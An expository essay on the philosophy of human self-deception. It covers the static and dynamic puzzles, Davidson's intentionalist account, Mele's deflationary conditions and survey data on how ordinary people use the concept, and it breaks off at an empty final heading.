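# Self-Deception and the Conflict Between What People Avow and What They Avoid

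## What self-deception is and why it is puzzling

Self-deception is a kind of irrationality in which people's wants or feelings lead them to hold, or at least profess, a false view even though their evidence weighs against it. For example, a mother says that her teenage son does not smoke cannabis. She is not lying, and she would tell her sister the same thing in confidence. But she has smelled it on his clothes, and some weeks ago she stopped cleaning his room, where she would find it. If anyone asks about the room, she says that a boy of his age should look after his own things. The outline of this example comes from Krstić's *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025), which adds that such a mother may be deceiving herself about both the cannabis and her reason for avoiding the room.

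Philosophers write p for the claim the self-deceived person makes (here, "my son does not smoke cannabis") and not-p for its denial, which the evidence favours. The mother's sincere statement that p is an avowal. Her keeping out of the room is avoidance behaviour, which means staying away from places, people, messages or tests that would show whether p is true. Her avowal is evidence that she believes p, but her avoidance is evidence that she knows p is false, or at least doubts it.

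### A minimal definition, and the quarrel over it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) offers a minimal definition in which a person, because of some motive or emotion, seems to form and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, and may act in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. The definition says "seems" and "may" because some philosophers deny that the self-deceived person really believes the falsehood, and others deny that any awareness of the truth is needed. According to the entry, nearly everything about self-deception is disputed, including its definition. However, Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) finds broad agreement that a desire or emotion drives the process, and that self-deceivers have evidence that, by their own usual standards, should lead them to the better-supported belief.

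Ordinary usage does not seem to favor any one theory of self-deception, though philosophers on more than one side have claimed its support. In *Self-Deception: A Case Study in Folk Conceptual Structure*, Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2024) asked 160 adults to read four short stories and rate, from 0 to 100, how far each was a case of self-deception. The stories came in eight versions, which included or left out an intention to deceive oneself, an earlier true belief, and success in acquiring the false belief. Leaving out success lowered the average rating by about 14 points, leaving out the earlier true belief by about 8, and leaving out the intention by about 6. Yet the average stayed above the midpoint in every version, even the one with none of the three. The result for intention is the least certain, because readers still saw a good deal of intention in stories that expressly ruled it out.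 A second experiment, with 304 people, found that a motive was not strictly necessary either. A third suggested that the mixed results arise because individual readers are influenced by several features at once, not because different groups of readers use different definitions.

It is better to choose a definition of self-deception by asking what would explain the cases. In *Self-Deception Unmasked*, Mele (2000) compares self-deception with addiction. If researchers found that addictions are not diseases, people would conclude that the disease model was wrong, not that there are no addicts. Similarly, self-deception could still exist even if a favourite theory about what goes on inside the self-deceiver turned out to be false.

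How common self-deception is depends on how it is defined. Mele cites a survey in which 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another of a million high school seniors, in which a quarter put themselves in the top 1 per cent for getting along with others. Mele takes these figures to suggest that people sometimes deceive themselves. Van Leeuwen would attribute them to a general habit of self-flattery, which involves no particular desire and none of the strain visible in the mother. The surveys show that many people overrate themselves, but not that they are avoiding anything.

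### The static and dynamic puzzles

The traditional way to understand self-deception is to start from the deception of other people. A car dealer knows that a gearbox is failing, tells a buyer that it is sound, and means the buyer to believe it. The dealer believes not-p, the buyer comes to believe p, and the dealer brings this about on purpose. Mele traces the trouble to two assumptions that people draw from examples of this kind:

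1. A deceives B into believing p only if A knows, or at least truly believes, not-p, and causes B to believe p.
2. Deceiving is by definition intentional.

Now let the dealer and the buyer be the same person.

The first assumption leads to the dual-belief requirement, the claim that a self-deceived person must believe not-p as the deceiver and p as the deceived. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* illustrates it with William, who has deceived himself into thinking that he will be the world's next Marcel Proust. On this model, William believes both that he will be the next Proust and that he will not. The static puzzle is how one person can hold both beliefs at the same time.

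How bad the puzzle is depends on which of several states William is supposed to be in. They are easy to run together:

- William believes p, and it is not the case that William believes p. This description contradicts itself, so nobody could satisfy it.
- William believes the single proposition "p and not-p". He would have to accept an open contradiction.
- William believes p, and William also believes not-p. These are two beliefs with opposite contents, and he may never have put them side by side.

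Donald Davidson, whose work on divided minds shaped much of the debate, placed the self-deceiver in the last of these states. The state is strange, but describing it involves no contradiction, so Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, treat it as the version that leaves philosophers room to look for an explanation. It is still puzzling because William's two beliefs are such obvious opposites and, on the traditional model, recognising the unwelcome one leads him to cultivate the other. He can hardly have forgotten a belief that motivates him in this way. Mele points out that a strict copy of the dealer and the buyer would be worse still. The dealer lacks the belief that p while the buyer has it, so William, in both roles at once, would be in the first state, which is impossible.

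The first assumption does not require the two beliefs to be held at the same time. Mele imagines a liar who mails a letter asserting p while confident of not-p, but who has come to believe p by the time the letter arrives. The reader is deceived, but the writer never believes not-p while the reader believes p. The beliefs have to overlap only if we also assume that self-deception must resemble the typical case of deceit, in which the liar continues to know the truth.

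The dynamic puzzle comes from the second assumption. If the mother deceives herself intentionally, she has a plan, something like "keep out of the room so as to go on thinking he is clean". A buyer who knew the dealer's plan would not fall for it, and the mother should be even harder to fool, because the plan is her own. The puzzle is how a plan to deceive oneself can work when the planner knows about it. Denying that she has a plan raises another problem. She still cleans the kitchen and the stairs, and has stopped cleaning only the room that could prove her wrong, which needs an explanation even if she does not avoid it intentionally.

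The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why people keep the model despite these problems: it separates self-deception from mere error, and it explains why people hold self-deceivers responsible. A few philosophers, including Mary Haight and David Kipp, have kept the model and concluded that self-deception, so understood, cannot happen.

Most philosophers have tried to resolve the puzzle, either by dividing the mind or by revising the model. Those who divide the mind keep the two beliefs apart, or give one part of the mind the job of misleading the rest. Many who hold the intentionalist account (that self-deceivers bring about their own false belief on purpose) rely on a division of this sort. The standing objection, which Baghramian and Nicholson quote from Sissela Bok, is that the parts would themselves have to be capable of self-deception, and so would need parts of their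 own. Those who revise the model drop one of its requirements. The deflationary account requires only a false belief caused by motivated bias, some philosophers replace the welcome belief with a mere avowal, and others hold that the person is in a state between belief and its absence. The objection to these revisions is that they leave too little deception in self-deception. Krstić tries to answer it by redefining deception. On this definition, a snake that plays dead deceives a predator because the behaviour's function is to mislead, whatever the snake has in mind, and a person's habit of blaming the boss for every failure could deceive that person in the same way.

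### Lying, error, wishful thinking and wilful ignorance

Self-deception differs from both lying and honest error. Van Leeuwen illustrates this with a politician, Jeff, who tells voters that his opponent's measures will damage the public schools, when in fact they would probably help. If Jeff knows this, he is lying. If he believes the claim because his campaign manager has just handed him a credible-looking report, he is honestly mistaken. He is self-deceived if he wants something to attack his opponent with and has become convinced that the measures are harmful, against what he could easily see. He may give the same speech in all three cases. The self-deceived Jeff is sincere, unlike the liar, and he differs from the honestly mistaken Jeff in his motive and in how he has treated the evidence.

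Mele and Krstić disagree about whether an honest mistake can count as deceiving someone. Mele once told his daughter that her schoolbooks were on his desk, mistakenly believing they were. He says he thereby deceived her in a legitimate dictionary sense, because he caused her to believe something false. If that sense is enough, then deceiving requires neither intention nor a contrary belief, and both puzzles lose their basis. Krstić, discussing a version with a son and some keys, replies that this is misleading by mistake, and that mistakes are not deceptions. Krstić's view probably fits common usage better, but Mele does not rely much on the example. He concedes that it matters little if typical self-deceivers do know the truth and set out to hide it, and whether they do can only be settled by studying self-deceivers.

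Wishful thinkers believe something because they want it to be true, and have no strong evidence against it. An applicant who has heard nothing since the interview, and is sure that an offer is coming, is thinking wishfully. If the firm has since announced that it hired someone else, and the applicant explains the announcement away, that begins to look like self-deception. The boundary between the two is unclear. Some intentionalists say that self-deception, unlike wishful thinking, is intentional. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, suggests that the two may differ only in how strong the contrary evidence is, which would make the difference a matter of degree.

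The wilfully ignorant suspect an unwelcome truth and choose not to find out. Lynch's *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception* gives the example of Burke, whose symptoms could come from a harmless condition or from an incurable and mostly fatal one, and who avoids the doctor because he would rather not know. Burke reasonably suspects that he has the fatal condition, knows that he is avoiding the test, and could say so. Self-deceivers cannot be fully aware of their condition in this way, because people begin to lose a belief as soon as they see that it is false or unwarranted.

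Many writers have treated wilful ignorance as a kind of self-deception, understandably, since from outside Burke and the mother are doing the same thing. They differ in what they would say. If the mother admitted that she would rather not know what is in the room, she would be in Burke's position. Instead, she says there is nothing to know and gives a reason to do with tidiness for staying out. Burke's case also shows that avoidance alone proves little. A suspicion that he is dying and a wish not to have it confirmed fully explain his conduct, so we need not credit him with a hidden belief that he is. The mother may have such a belief about her son, but her staying out of the room does not establish it.

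A person can also move from wilful ignorance to self-deception. Albert Speer, a senior minister under Hitler, wrote that a colleague warned him never to accept an invitation to visit a concentration camp, and that he then asked nobody what was happening there. Lynch accepts this doubtful testimony for the sake of argument, and on that reading Speer was wilfully ignorant. He would have deceived himself if he had gone on to persuade himself that the colleague was easily shocked, or had seen some isolated incident, and so there was nothing to look into.

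### Straight and twisted self-deception

All the cases of self-deception so far are what Mele calls straight self-deception, in which people deceive themselves into believing something they want to be true, for instance that they are not seriously ill or that a relative is innocent of a crime. In twisted self-deception the belief is unwelcome, as when an insecure, jealous husband believes on flimsy evidence that his wife is having an affair.

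Twisted cases rule out the simple theory that self-deceivers always want p to be true. They also pose a problem for the view that self-deceivers set out to acquire a belief they desire, because it is hard to see why the husband would try to acquire this one. But an unwelcome belief may still serve some other want. Someone anxious about fire comes to believe that the stove is on, goes back to check, and feels calmer for having checked. So even when a belief is clearly painful, the question of what the person who holds it wants remains open.

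### What the person believes and what the person wants

The mother's case raises the questions of what she believes about p and what she wants. She might believe both p and not-p, or only the welcome claim, or only the unwelcome one, or there might be no definite answer. Van Leeuwen reports a disagreement over whether the motive in self-deception is a desire that p be true or a desire to believe p. The difference matters because a mother who wants her son to be free of cannabis has good reason to look in his room, since she can do something about any she finds, while one who wants to go on believing that he is free of it has good reason to stay out.

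The answers also depend on each other. Her staying out is evidence of a suspicion only if she would otherwise have gone in, and it is evidence of a wish to keep her belief only if she thinks something inside may threaten it. An observer who has settled either what she wants or what she believes can infer the other from her behaviour, but the behaviour alone does not establish both. Each of the following sections addresses both questions for one case or one body of evidence.

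## Deceiving oneself on purpose: the learner driver

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, imagines a learner driver, Carlos, who must retake the driving test after failing it twice. His instructor has said discouraging things, but Carlos knows the examiner personally and has faith in his own charm. Although he can see that the evidence as a whole points to failure, he finds the thought of failing at anything painful, and he gets himself to believe that he will pass. Here p is "I will pass" and not-p is "I will fail". Davidson uses the case to defend an intentionalist account that keeps both features that cause the puzzles: Carlos means to change his own belief, and the unwelcome belief remains when he succeeds.

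### How Carlos does it

Carlos starts with practical reasoning. Other things being equal, it is better to avoid pain, and believing that he will fail is painful, so it would be better not to believe it. He cannot get out of the test, so it would be better to believe that he will pass. He then acts to bring about that belief. He may look for new evidence in his favour, or just dwell on the friendly examiner and turn his attention away from the two failures.

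So far Davidson finds nothing irrational in what Carlos does. Carlos's pain gives him a reason to want the belief, just as a cash prize for believing it would. It gives him no evidence about his driving, but he has not yet confused a reason to want a belief with evidence for it. If he found new evidence that seemed to him to outweigh the old, or forgot the old evidence, his beliefs would be consistent, though one might be false.

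Carlos comes to believe he will pass while still thinking that his evidence favours failure. Davidson calls this condition "weakness of the warrant", by analogy with weakness of will, in which people judge that one action is best, all things considered, and then do another. Carlos violates the requirement of total evidence, the rule that we should believe whichever hypothesis all our relevant evidence best supports. He accepts this rule himself, since he follows it in most of his thinking. Weakness of the warrant can have many causes, but Davidson counts it as self-deception only when people bring it on themselves, intending to produce the belief.

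Davidson thinks Carlos must remain aware of the bad news, but other philosophers disagree. David Pears suggested that self-deceivers forget, or otherwise hide from themselves, how they came by the belief, and Kent Bach that they cannot go on believing in the weight of the contrary evidence. Davidson replies that such people have reached a pleasantly consistent frame of mind, and that Carlos is unlikely to be so lucky. The test is coming and he remembers the last two, so he always risks losing the happy belief and needs a continuing motive to maintain it. His awareness of the evidence supplies that motive. This is plausible for Carlos, but Davidson also concedes that his disagreement with Pears and Bach may be partly about which state to call self-deception. To that extent, his claim that the unwelcome belief survives reflects how he chooses to use the term rather than a discovery about self-deceivers.

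If Carlos ever considered the two beliefs together, he would lose one of them. Davidson concludes that a boundary in Carlos's mind separates them. In Davidson's example, I want you to come into my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower there. You crave a closer look and come in. My wish caused your craving, but it was not your reason for anything, and neither of us was irrational, because the cause is in one mind and the effect in another. Davidson thinks something similar happens inside Carlos. His wish to avoid pain causes a belief without being any reason to think the belief true. The boundary shuts out the requirement of total evidence, which would otherwise require him to consider everything he knows. In the extreme case it also shuts out the belief that he will fail, though that belief still affects him.

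The two sides of the boundary are parts of what Davidson calls "a single mind not wholly integrated", not two little people. Both sides contain almost everything Carlos thinks about cars, examiners and tests. They have to, or his opposite beliefs would not be about the same test.

### Stronger divisions, divisions in time, and no contrary belief

Other intentionalists divide the mind more deeply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amélie Rorty's division is the most extreme, with a deceiving part that has its own beliefs, desires and intentions. Pears's is intermediate, but his deceiving part is still a separate centre of agency. Griffioen (2010), in *The irrational project*, contrasts real structural divisions of this kind with Davidson's functional ones, where some mental states merely behave like a separate group because they are better integrated with each other than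 with the rest. A deep division makes the deceit easier to understand, since one part can keep a secret from another. But Krstić objects that one part of Carlos would then be deceiving another, when the question was how Carlos deceives himself.

One can also divide the person over time. An official who has broken the law destroys the records and plants false diary entries and emails, expecting to forget having done so. When investigators arrive a year later, the official reads the diary and sincerely believes in their own innocence. The official never holds both beliefs at once, and has forgotten the plan by the time it succeeds, so both puzzles disappear. Davidson considers a smaller case, in which someone writes the wrong date for an unpleasant meeting in an appointment book and relies on a bad memory to forget the right one. He denies that this is pure self-deception, because the intention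 does not sustain the belief and nobody need be irrational at any point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most self-deception is much quicker. For example, a philosopher can become convinced that their article is excellent while reading an accurate and damning rejection letter.

However, someone who plans to acquire a belief can remember the plan and still keep the belief, provided they come to think the plan led them to something true. The same entry describes an atheist who sets out to acquire a belief in God because it is a good bet, succeeds, and looks back on the scheme as the misguided path by which God's grace led him to the truth. Carlos might similarly say that he started telling himself he would pass only to calm his nerves, and that once he was calm he noticed how much he had improved.

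William Talbott and José Luis Bermúdez hold that self-deception is intentional but does not require a contrary belief. For Talbott, self-deceivers intentionally bias their own thinking in favour of p because they want to believe p whether or not it is true. Carlos could do this while undecided about his chances. Bermúdez (2017) points out in *Self-deception and Selectivity* that people can intend to get themselves to believe p without intending to deceive themselves. If Carlos has no settled belief that he will fail, the static puzzle does not arise, and his mind needs to be much less divided. Talbott thinks the remaining divisions can be "innocent", meaning that we already need them to explain ordinary behaviour.

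### Does something have to choose?

Intentions cause trouble, so we need a reason to believe in them. The main argument for them is Bermúdez's selectivity problem. People want many things badly without being inclined to believe that they have them. Someone may long for a sick dog to recover and see clearly that it is dying. So the strength of a desire does not explain why it biases belief in one case when an equally strong desire leaves belief alone in another. Bermúdez argues that the difference is that self-deceivers also intend to acquire the belief. Mele answers that the difference is how much harm being wrong would do. Bermúdez replies that we could be wrong about a great many things with little harm, yet we deceive ourselves about only a few of them.

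Jurjako (2013), in *Self-Deception and the Selectivity Problem*, turns the argument against its author. Intentions often fail. I can intend to hit the bullseye and miss, so an intention to believe p does not explain why someone succeeded in believing it. A deeper difficulty is that intentions themselves need explaining. Jennifer goes to the shop because she wants candy and believes the shop sells it, and adding that she intended to go explains little more. If strong desires usually fail to bias belief, they also usually fail to produce an intention to believe. We still need to know why Carlos formed such an intention about his driving test when he simply puts up with other painful thoughts. Jurjako sees two possible answers. The intention might arise by chance, which explains nothing, or from a conscious decision, which would explain it, but ordinary self-deceivers make no such decision.

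Bermúdez accepts that chance is no answer and that most self-deceivers do not deliberate, but thinks that intentions can also come from the way people frame their situation. A husband who ignores the signs of his wife's affair may see believing in her as an act of trust and loyalty. He wants to be the sort of person who believes in her, so he intentionally comes to believe in her without consciously choosing to.

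This is probably a fair description of some husbands, but it does not rescue the argument. Other husbands also see trust as a form of loyalty, yet conclude that their wives are having affairs. We can ask why the frame led to an intention in one marriage and not in the other, just as we asked about the desire. If the frame does explain the difference, it may do so without an intention. A man who thinks of trust as loyalty might read a hotel receipt charitably without aiming to believe anything in particular. The selectivity problem is a good objection to any theory based only on how strongly people want p to be true, but it gives no special support to theories that appeal to intentions.

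### The dynamic puzzle and the charge of invention

Davidson's distinction between self-deception and lying to oneself helps answer whether Carlos's plan can work if he knows about it. Liars must intend their audience not to notice that they are misrepresenting what they believe. Nobody could do that to themselves, since they would have to act on an intention while intending not to recognise it. Carlos only needs to intend to become confident that he will pass, and he could admit to that intention, as people do when they openly try to build up their confidence before exams.

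The difficulty comes later, because to be convinced, Carlos has to see the friendly examiner as a good enough reason for optimism while knowing that he has stopped thinking about his two failures because they hurt. The boundary prevents him from putting these together, but it is not clear how the boundary gets there. If Carlos sets it up on purpose, he has to know what he is shutting out and why, and the dynamic puzzle returns. Davidson says that the desire to avoid the unwelcome conclusion causes the boundary but is not a reason for it. In that case, the step that makes the deception possible is not something Carlos does for a reason. He directs his attention on purpose, and after that a wish distorts his thinking, much as it would on a deflationary account.

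Bilodeau (2001), in *La satisfaction d'être dupe*, argues that practical reasoning of the kind attributed to Carlos would defeat itself, and that the partition, which Davidson took from the analysis of weakness of will, does not carry over to self-deception. A weak-willed man can stay up late arguing about politics while knowing that he ought to go to bed, but Carlos cannot see his own condition that clearly and remain in it.

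Critics also charge that philosophers invented these partitions to get out of a difficulty. John Heil complained that the divided mind looks implausible once someone spells out the metaphor, and that other models explain irrationality without it. Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson against both complaints. Davidson himself defends the boundaries only as "conceptual aids", which nobody discovers by introspection. He uses them to show that self-deception is conceivable, not to explain it psychologically. He even allows that talk of partition may "just" express the idea that someone holds certain thoughts apart.

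If so, Davidson has not invented anything, but he has not explained much either. Saying that Carlos has a boundary between his beliefs then only repeats that he does not put them together. Griffioen similarly argues that even if some minds do have partitions, the partitions alone do not explain self-deception, let alone intentional self-deception. Deeper divisions would explain more, but we would need evidence for them. Krstić compares the deceiving subsystem to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. Phlogiston explained a good deal but did not exist. The best hope of finding evidence for a deeper division is probably psychological research on goals that people seem to pursue flexibly without being aware of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this research controversial, and some philosophers doubt that it applies to self-deception.

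### Acting on purpose without meaning to deceive

Perhaps Carlos acts intentionally but does not intend to give himself a belief. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, argues that philosophers have conflated two questions. One is whether self-deceivers intend to acquire the false belief. The other is whether they acquire it through actions they perform because they want p to be true, or through some mechanism that the desire merely triggers, as a desire for food makes people salivate. Lynch thinks self-deceivers acquire the belief through their actions but do not intend to acquire it.

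Lynch supports this with experiments such as one from 1992 by Liberman and Chaiken. They gave women an article claiming that caffeine greatly increases the risk of a breast disease associated with cancer. Women who drank two to seven cups of coffee a day were, on average, more sceptical of the claim than women who drank none. Lynch thinks such results arise mainly because people intend to find any problems with unwelcome evidence. Someone who hopes that an article is wrong has an ordinary reason to check it for mistakes, and can be fully aware of doing so. She goes wrong because she would not have checked a welcome article as hard. Mele, discussing an earlier version of the experiment, mentions both this possibility and the possibility that the women threatened by the claim read the article less carefully than the others did.

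Lynch's theory can explain Carlos's self-deception without a secret plan. Carlos goes over his instructor's remarks and notices that the man is gloomy with everybody. He recalls that it was raining on the day of his second test. He never examines his faith in his own charm as critically, and he ends up expecting to pass, though he did none of this in order to expect it. The dynamic puzzle does not arise, and we can still hold Carlos responsible, because his belief results from what he did and failed to do. The theory fits avoidance less well. The mother who no longer cleans her son's room is making sure she does not come across evidence, rather than looking for flaws in it. Lynch counts omissions as well as actions among the causes of self-deception, but neglecting only that room looks more like an attempt to protect a belief than a failure to be thorough.

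The functional definition that Krstić applies to the snake playing dead also covers self-deception. People deceive themselves about p, on this analysis, when three conditions hold:

1. They behave in a certain way because of a desire, emotion or interest, or as part of a strategy that need not be conscious.
2. The function of that behaviour, in the circumstances, is to mislead.
3. Because it has this function, the behaviour leaves them misled about p.

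The model is a predatory firefly of the genus *Photuris*, whose females imitate the answering flash of another genus and eat the males that come down to mate. The female has no idea of misleading anyone, and flashes because food tends to arrive when she does. Krstić finds a human parallel in Renaissance Venice, where some women used belladonna to enlarge their pupils and look more attractive. It worked, but according to modern studies that Krstić cites, large pupils attract people by giving a false impression of sexual interest. The women intended the result without knowing how it came about. In the same way, Carlos may think about the friendly examiner because he finds that it calms him down, without realising that it calms him by misleading him about his chances.

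This account handles the dynamic puzzle well, since Carlos can know everything he intends and still not know that he is misleading himself. It also keeps more of the deception in self-deception than Lynch's does. But it depends heavily on the claim that the behaviour's function is to mislead. Krstić defines a thing's function as whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected it for, and distinguishes this from the benefit that follows. On this view, a heart's function is to beat, and blood circulates as a result. Many people would say that the heart's function is to circulate the blood. They could equally say that the function of Carlos's habit is to calm him and that it misleads him as a side effect, in which case he would not be deceiving himself. It is hard to see what facts about Carlos would settle this.

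### What Carlos believes and wants

In the strongest version of Davidson's account, Carlos believes that he will pass and also believes that he will fail. He need not be certain of either, but if his confidence in each is above 0.5, the two add up to more than 1, which is why he must not consider them together. Davidson's definition of self-deception also includes a weaker version, in which Carlos believes that he will pass and recognises only that his evidence makes failure more likely. He is still irrational, but he does not satisfy the dual-belief requirement, because one of his beliefs is about the test and the other is about the evidence.

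Davidson made Carlos up and tells us what he believes, so the example cannot show that real people are ever in the stronger state. With real people we have to go by what they say and do, and Davidson holds that speech gives no more direct access to the mind than other behaviour does. We have to interpret both together, in whatever way makes the best sense of the person. This makes it difficult to attribute opposite beliefs to anyone. As Davidson admits, if a man believes he is not stout, we could hardly have a better reason to think he does not believe he is stout.

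Griffioen quotes David Shapiro's description of therapy patients who insist, too loudly, that they know they did the right thing, and who seem to look past the listener as if practising a speech. Griffioen takes this as a sign of inner conflict, and it probably is, but people also talk like this when they are merely unsure.

Other self-deceivers show no such sign. Lynch describes PJ Howard, whose partner, Sharon Collins, received a six-year sentence from an Irish court in 2008 for plotting to have him and his two sons killed. Howard wrote to the prosecutors urging them not to charge her, kissed her as he left the witness box, and paid private investigators to verify her story. Lynch sees no reason to think he secretly believed or suspected the truth. Howard was not avoiding the evidence when he hired investigators, so his case is a good example of someone believing only p, but it is less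 useful for understanding people who do avoid the evidence.

In Davidson's account, Carlos's reasoning begins from the pain of expecting to fail, and he wants to be rid of that expectation. Believing that he will pass would satisfy this desire, even if he then failed. Talbott's self-deceiver also wants the belief, whereas in Lynch's theory the desire that drives self-deception is the desire for p to be true, in this case the desire to pass. If somebody offered Carlos a frank assessment of his driving, the desire to pass would incline him to accept it and the desire to believe he will pass would incline him to refuse. The mother outside her son's room would face the same conflict. Most learners in Carlos's position would have both desires, so if he refused, we could not conclude that he did not care about passing.

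## Biased belief without intention: the cancer specialist

Mele's deflationary account of self-deception requires only a motivated false belief. Carlos also intends to change his own belief and still believes he will fail, but the account requires neither. This is easy to accept for someone like PJ Howard, who gave no sign of knowing the truth about Sharon Collins. It is harder to accept for a character created by Amélie Rorty, whom Porcher (2012) uses in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception* to argue that the account fails.

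Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist, has the symptoms of a late-stage and currently incurable cancer. Even the most junior medical student would recognise them, but she ignores them or describes them as something else. She was never particularly private, yet she now changes the subject when friends ask about her health. She is drawing up a detailed will, although she is young, far from rich and not given to financial planning. She seldom used to write letters and kept her affections to herself, but she has started sending effusive letters to distant friends and relatives, hinting at farewell and urging them to visit soon.

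Let p be "I do not have cancer", or "I am well" for short. Androvna sincerely says that she is well. She deals with her symptoms and her friends as someone protecting a belief that p might, but her will and letters suggest that she knows she is dying.

### Mele's conditions

Mele has never offered a full definition of self-deception, but he gives conditions that are jointly sufficient for entering self-deception in coming to believe p. The first four below come from *Self-Deception Unmasked*, and *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (Mele 2012) adds the last two.

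1. The belief that p is false. Androvna has cancer, so her belief that she is well is false.
2. A motive biases the way the person treats evidence that bears on p. Androvna misdescribes symptoms that she would spot at once in a patient.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way. Suppose instead that Androvna's refusal to look at a scan worried a colleague so much that he forged a clean one, and the forgery convinced her. Her bias would have caused her belief, but by too roundabout a route. Nothing like this happens in Rorty's story.
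4. The evidence the person has supports not-p better than p. Androvna has the symptoms and the training to interpret them.
5. The person consciously believes that there is a significant chance that not-p. Mele thinks this is true of Androvna, and uses it to explain her will.
6. The belief comes from reflective, critical reasoning, which the person wrongly regards as properly directed. Rorty does not describe Androvna's reasoning, but she might go through the possible causes of each symptom, settle on a harmless one every time, and take this for good medicine.

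Mele added the fifth condition because critics complained that the original four left out the inner conflict typical of self-deceivers. Kent Bach, for example, thinks that self-deceivers must repeatedly avoid a truth that is "dangerously close at hand". Mele replies that conflict is common but not necessary. He imagines an academic, Rex, who reads the referees' reports on his rejected article and decides that the referees misunderstood it. A few days later, in a calmer mood, Rex sees that they were right. Mele thinks Rex was self-deceived even if he had felt no doubt before then. He therefore doesn't require the fifth condition for self-deception, but uses it to pick out a narrower group of cases that more of the critics should be willing to accept.

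The sixth condition answers a problem raised by Dion Scott-Kakures's example of a hungry cat, who mishears a noise as food going into her bowl and runs to the room it came from. If wishful mishearing is a biased treatment of evidence, and cats have beliefs, the cat may meet the original conditions, though few people would call her self-deceived. The sixth condition also helps with an objection from Richard Holton, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone might cheerfully admit to ignoring certain facts because they threaten a belief she cherishes. She could meet the original four conditions, but Holton would call her wilfully ignorant, since she makes no mistake about herself. She fails the sixth condition because she knows what is directing her thinking. Jordi Fernández objects that this condition excludes self-deceivers who never reflect on their reasons. That would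 be a serious fault in a definition, but it matters little for a set of sufficient conditions, which can leave some self-deceivers out.

### How a wish can bias belief

Mele describes several ways in which wanting p to be true can lead someone to believe it:

- People misread the evidence. Sid is in love with a classmate, Roz, who turns down his invitations and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. He decides that she is playing hard to get, and so treats evidence against his hopes as evidence for them. Androvna might similarly put her exhaustion down to long shifts.
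- They attend to only some of it. Beth is twelve and her father has recently died. She wants to have been his favourite child, so she enjoys the photographs and memories in which he dotes on her, and finds it painful to look at those in which he dotes on one of her brothers. She dwells on the first kind, neglects the second, and comes to believe that she was his favourite. In fact he much preferred her brothers' company, as the family albums amply show.
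- They gather evidence selectively. Betty works for a politician she admires and has heard that he is sexist. She combs through his voting record for signs that he is not, and asks the people in her own office what he is like. She may miss obvious evidence against him while finding obscure evidence in his favour.

Betty's case is why Mele does not regard the fourth condition as necessary. If she has searched selectively enough, the evidence she has may favour her candidate. Mele would still call her self-deceived, because much better evidence against the candidate was easily available.

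Beth does not need a plan to avoid a photograph of her brothers. It hurts to look at, so she turns the page. This explanation does not carry over directly to Sid or Androvna, because there is nothing intrinsically pleasant about misinterpreting a refusal or a symptom. Mele therefore appeals to biases that operate even when people do not care about the answer. People notice and remember vivid information more than dull information. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is why many suppose that more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter. When they test a hypothesis, they look more for evidence that confirms it than for evidence against it. A wish can trigger these biases by affecting which hypothesis people test. If Androvna asks herself whether she is overworked, rather than whether she has cancer, she will easily recall many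 late nights.

There is experimental evidence that motives affect belief in this way. In an earlier version of the caffeine experiment that Lynch cites, Ziva Kunda also found that women who used a lot of caffeine were less convinced of the danger. Mele reports that Kunda tested men too, whom the article did not threaten, and found a much smaller difference between heavy and light users, in the other direction. When the article described only a modest danger, the difference among the women disappeared. This is hard to explain unless the threat made heavy users more sceptical. But the women were rating, on a six-point scale, how convinced they were by a single article, which is very different from a cancer specialist overlooking her own cancer.

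### Whether people would call it self-deception

Even if Mele is right about what happens to Beth, someone might deny that it counts as self-deception. Isern-Mas and Hannikainen's survey is relevant here because it used stories adapted from Mele's own examples, including those of Beth, Betty and Sid. In the full traditional version, Beth knows the truth "deep down", sets out to make herself believe otherwise, and succeeds. In the first experiment, ratings for this version averaged 87 out of 100 across the four stories. The version closest to Mele's account, with a false belief but no intention or earlier knowledge, averaged 77, and the version with none of the three features still averaged 58. Whether the character acquired the false belief accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings, and earlier knowledge and intention for about 1 per cent each.

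The second experiment varied the cause of the mistake. Beth now spends her time looking at pictures of her father hiking. In one version this is because hiking was her favourite thing to do with him, in another because those pictures happen to catch her eye, and in a third because the pictures of him doing anything else are missing. When the characters ended up with a false belief, the average ratings were 69, 63 and 61 respectively. The cause accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, and whether the characters acquired the false belief accounted for about 5 per cent. These results fit poorly with Mele's account, because readers were nearly as willing to speak of self-deception when missing photographs had misled Beth as when her own wishes had.

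However, each of these readers saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. In the third experiment, 110 people each read 48 cases, covering every combination of features, and answered yes or no to whether each case was self-deception. The table gives the percentage of yes answers.

| Cause of the mistake | False belief and earlier true belief | False belief only | Earlier true belief only | Neither |
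|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to deceive oneself | 93 | 84 | 24 | 25 |
| Motive without intention | 90 | 63 | 12 | 10 |
| Bias without a motive | 80 | 50 | 15 | 11 |
| Outside accident | 64 | 32 | 11 | 8 |

Mele's kind of case, with a motive and a false belief but no earlier true belief, received 63 per cent, about twice as much as the same case with an accidental cause. This partly answers Krstić's objection that accounts not requiring intention allow people to deceive themselves by accident. Most people in this experiment distinguished being misled by a wish from being misled by a gap in the photograph album.

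Isern-Mas and Hannikainen conclude from the same answers that individual readers weigh several features at once. A model that adds up the features clearly fit better for 49 of the 110 people, and a strict definition for 13. The two fit about equally well for the other 48. Their conclusion that people treat no single feature as necessary is probably right about intention and earlier knowledge, but it is more doubtful for the false belief, since no case without one got more than 25 per cent. These low percentages are also a problem for critics of Mele who say that self-deceivers do not believe p at all. The wording may have contributed to them, because the phrase "a case of self-deception" suggests a finished state more than an attempt.

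### The costs of being wrong

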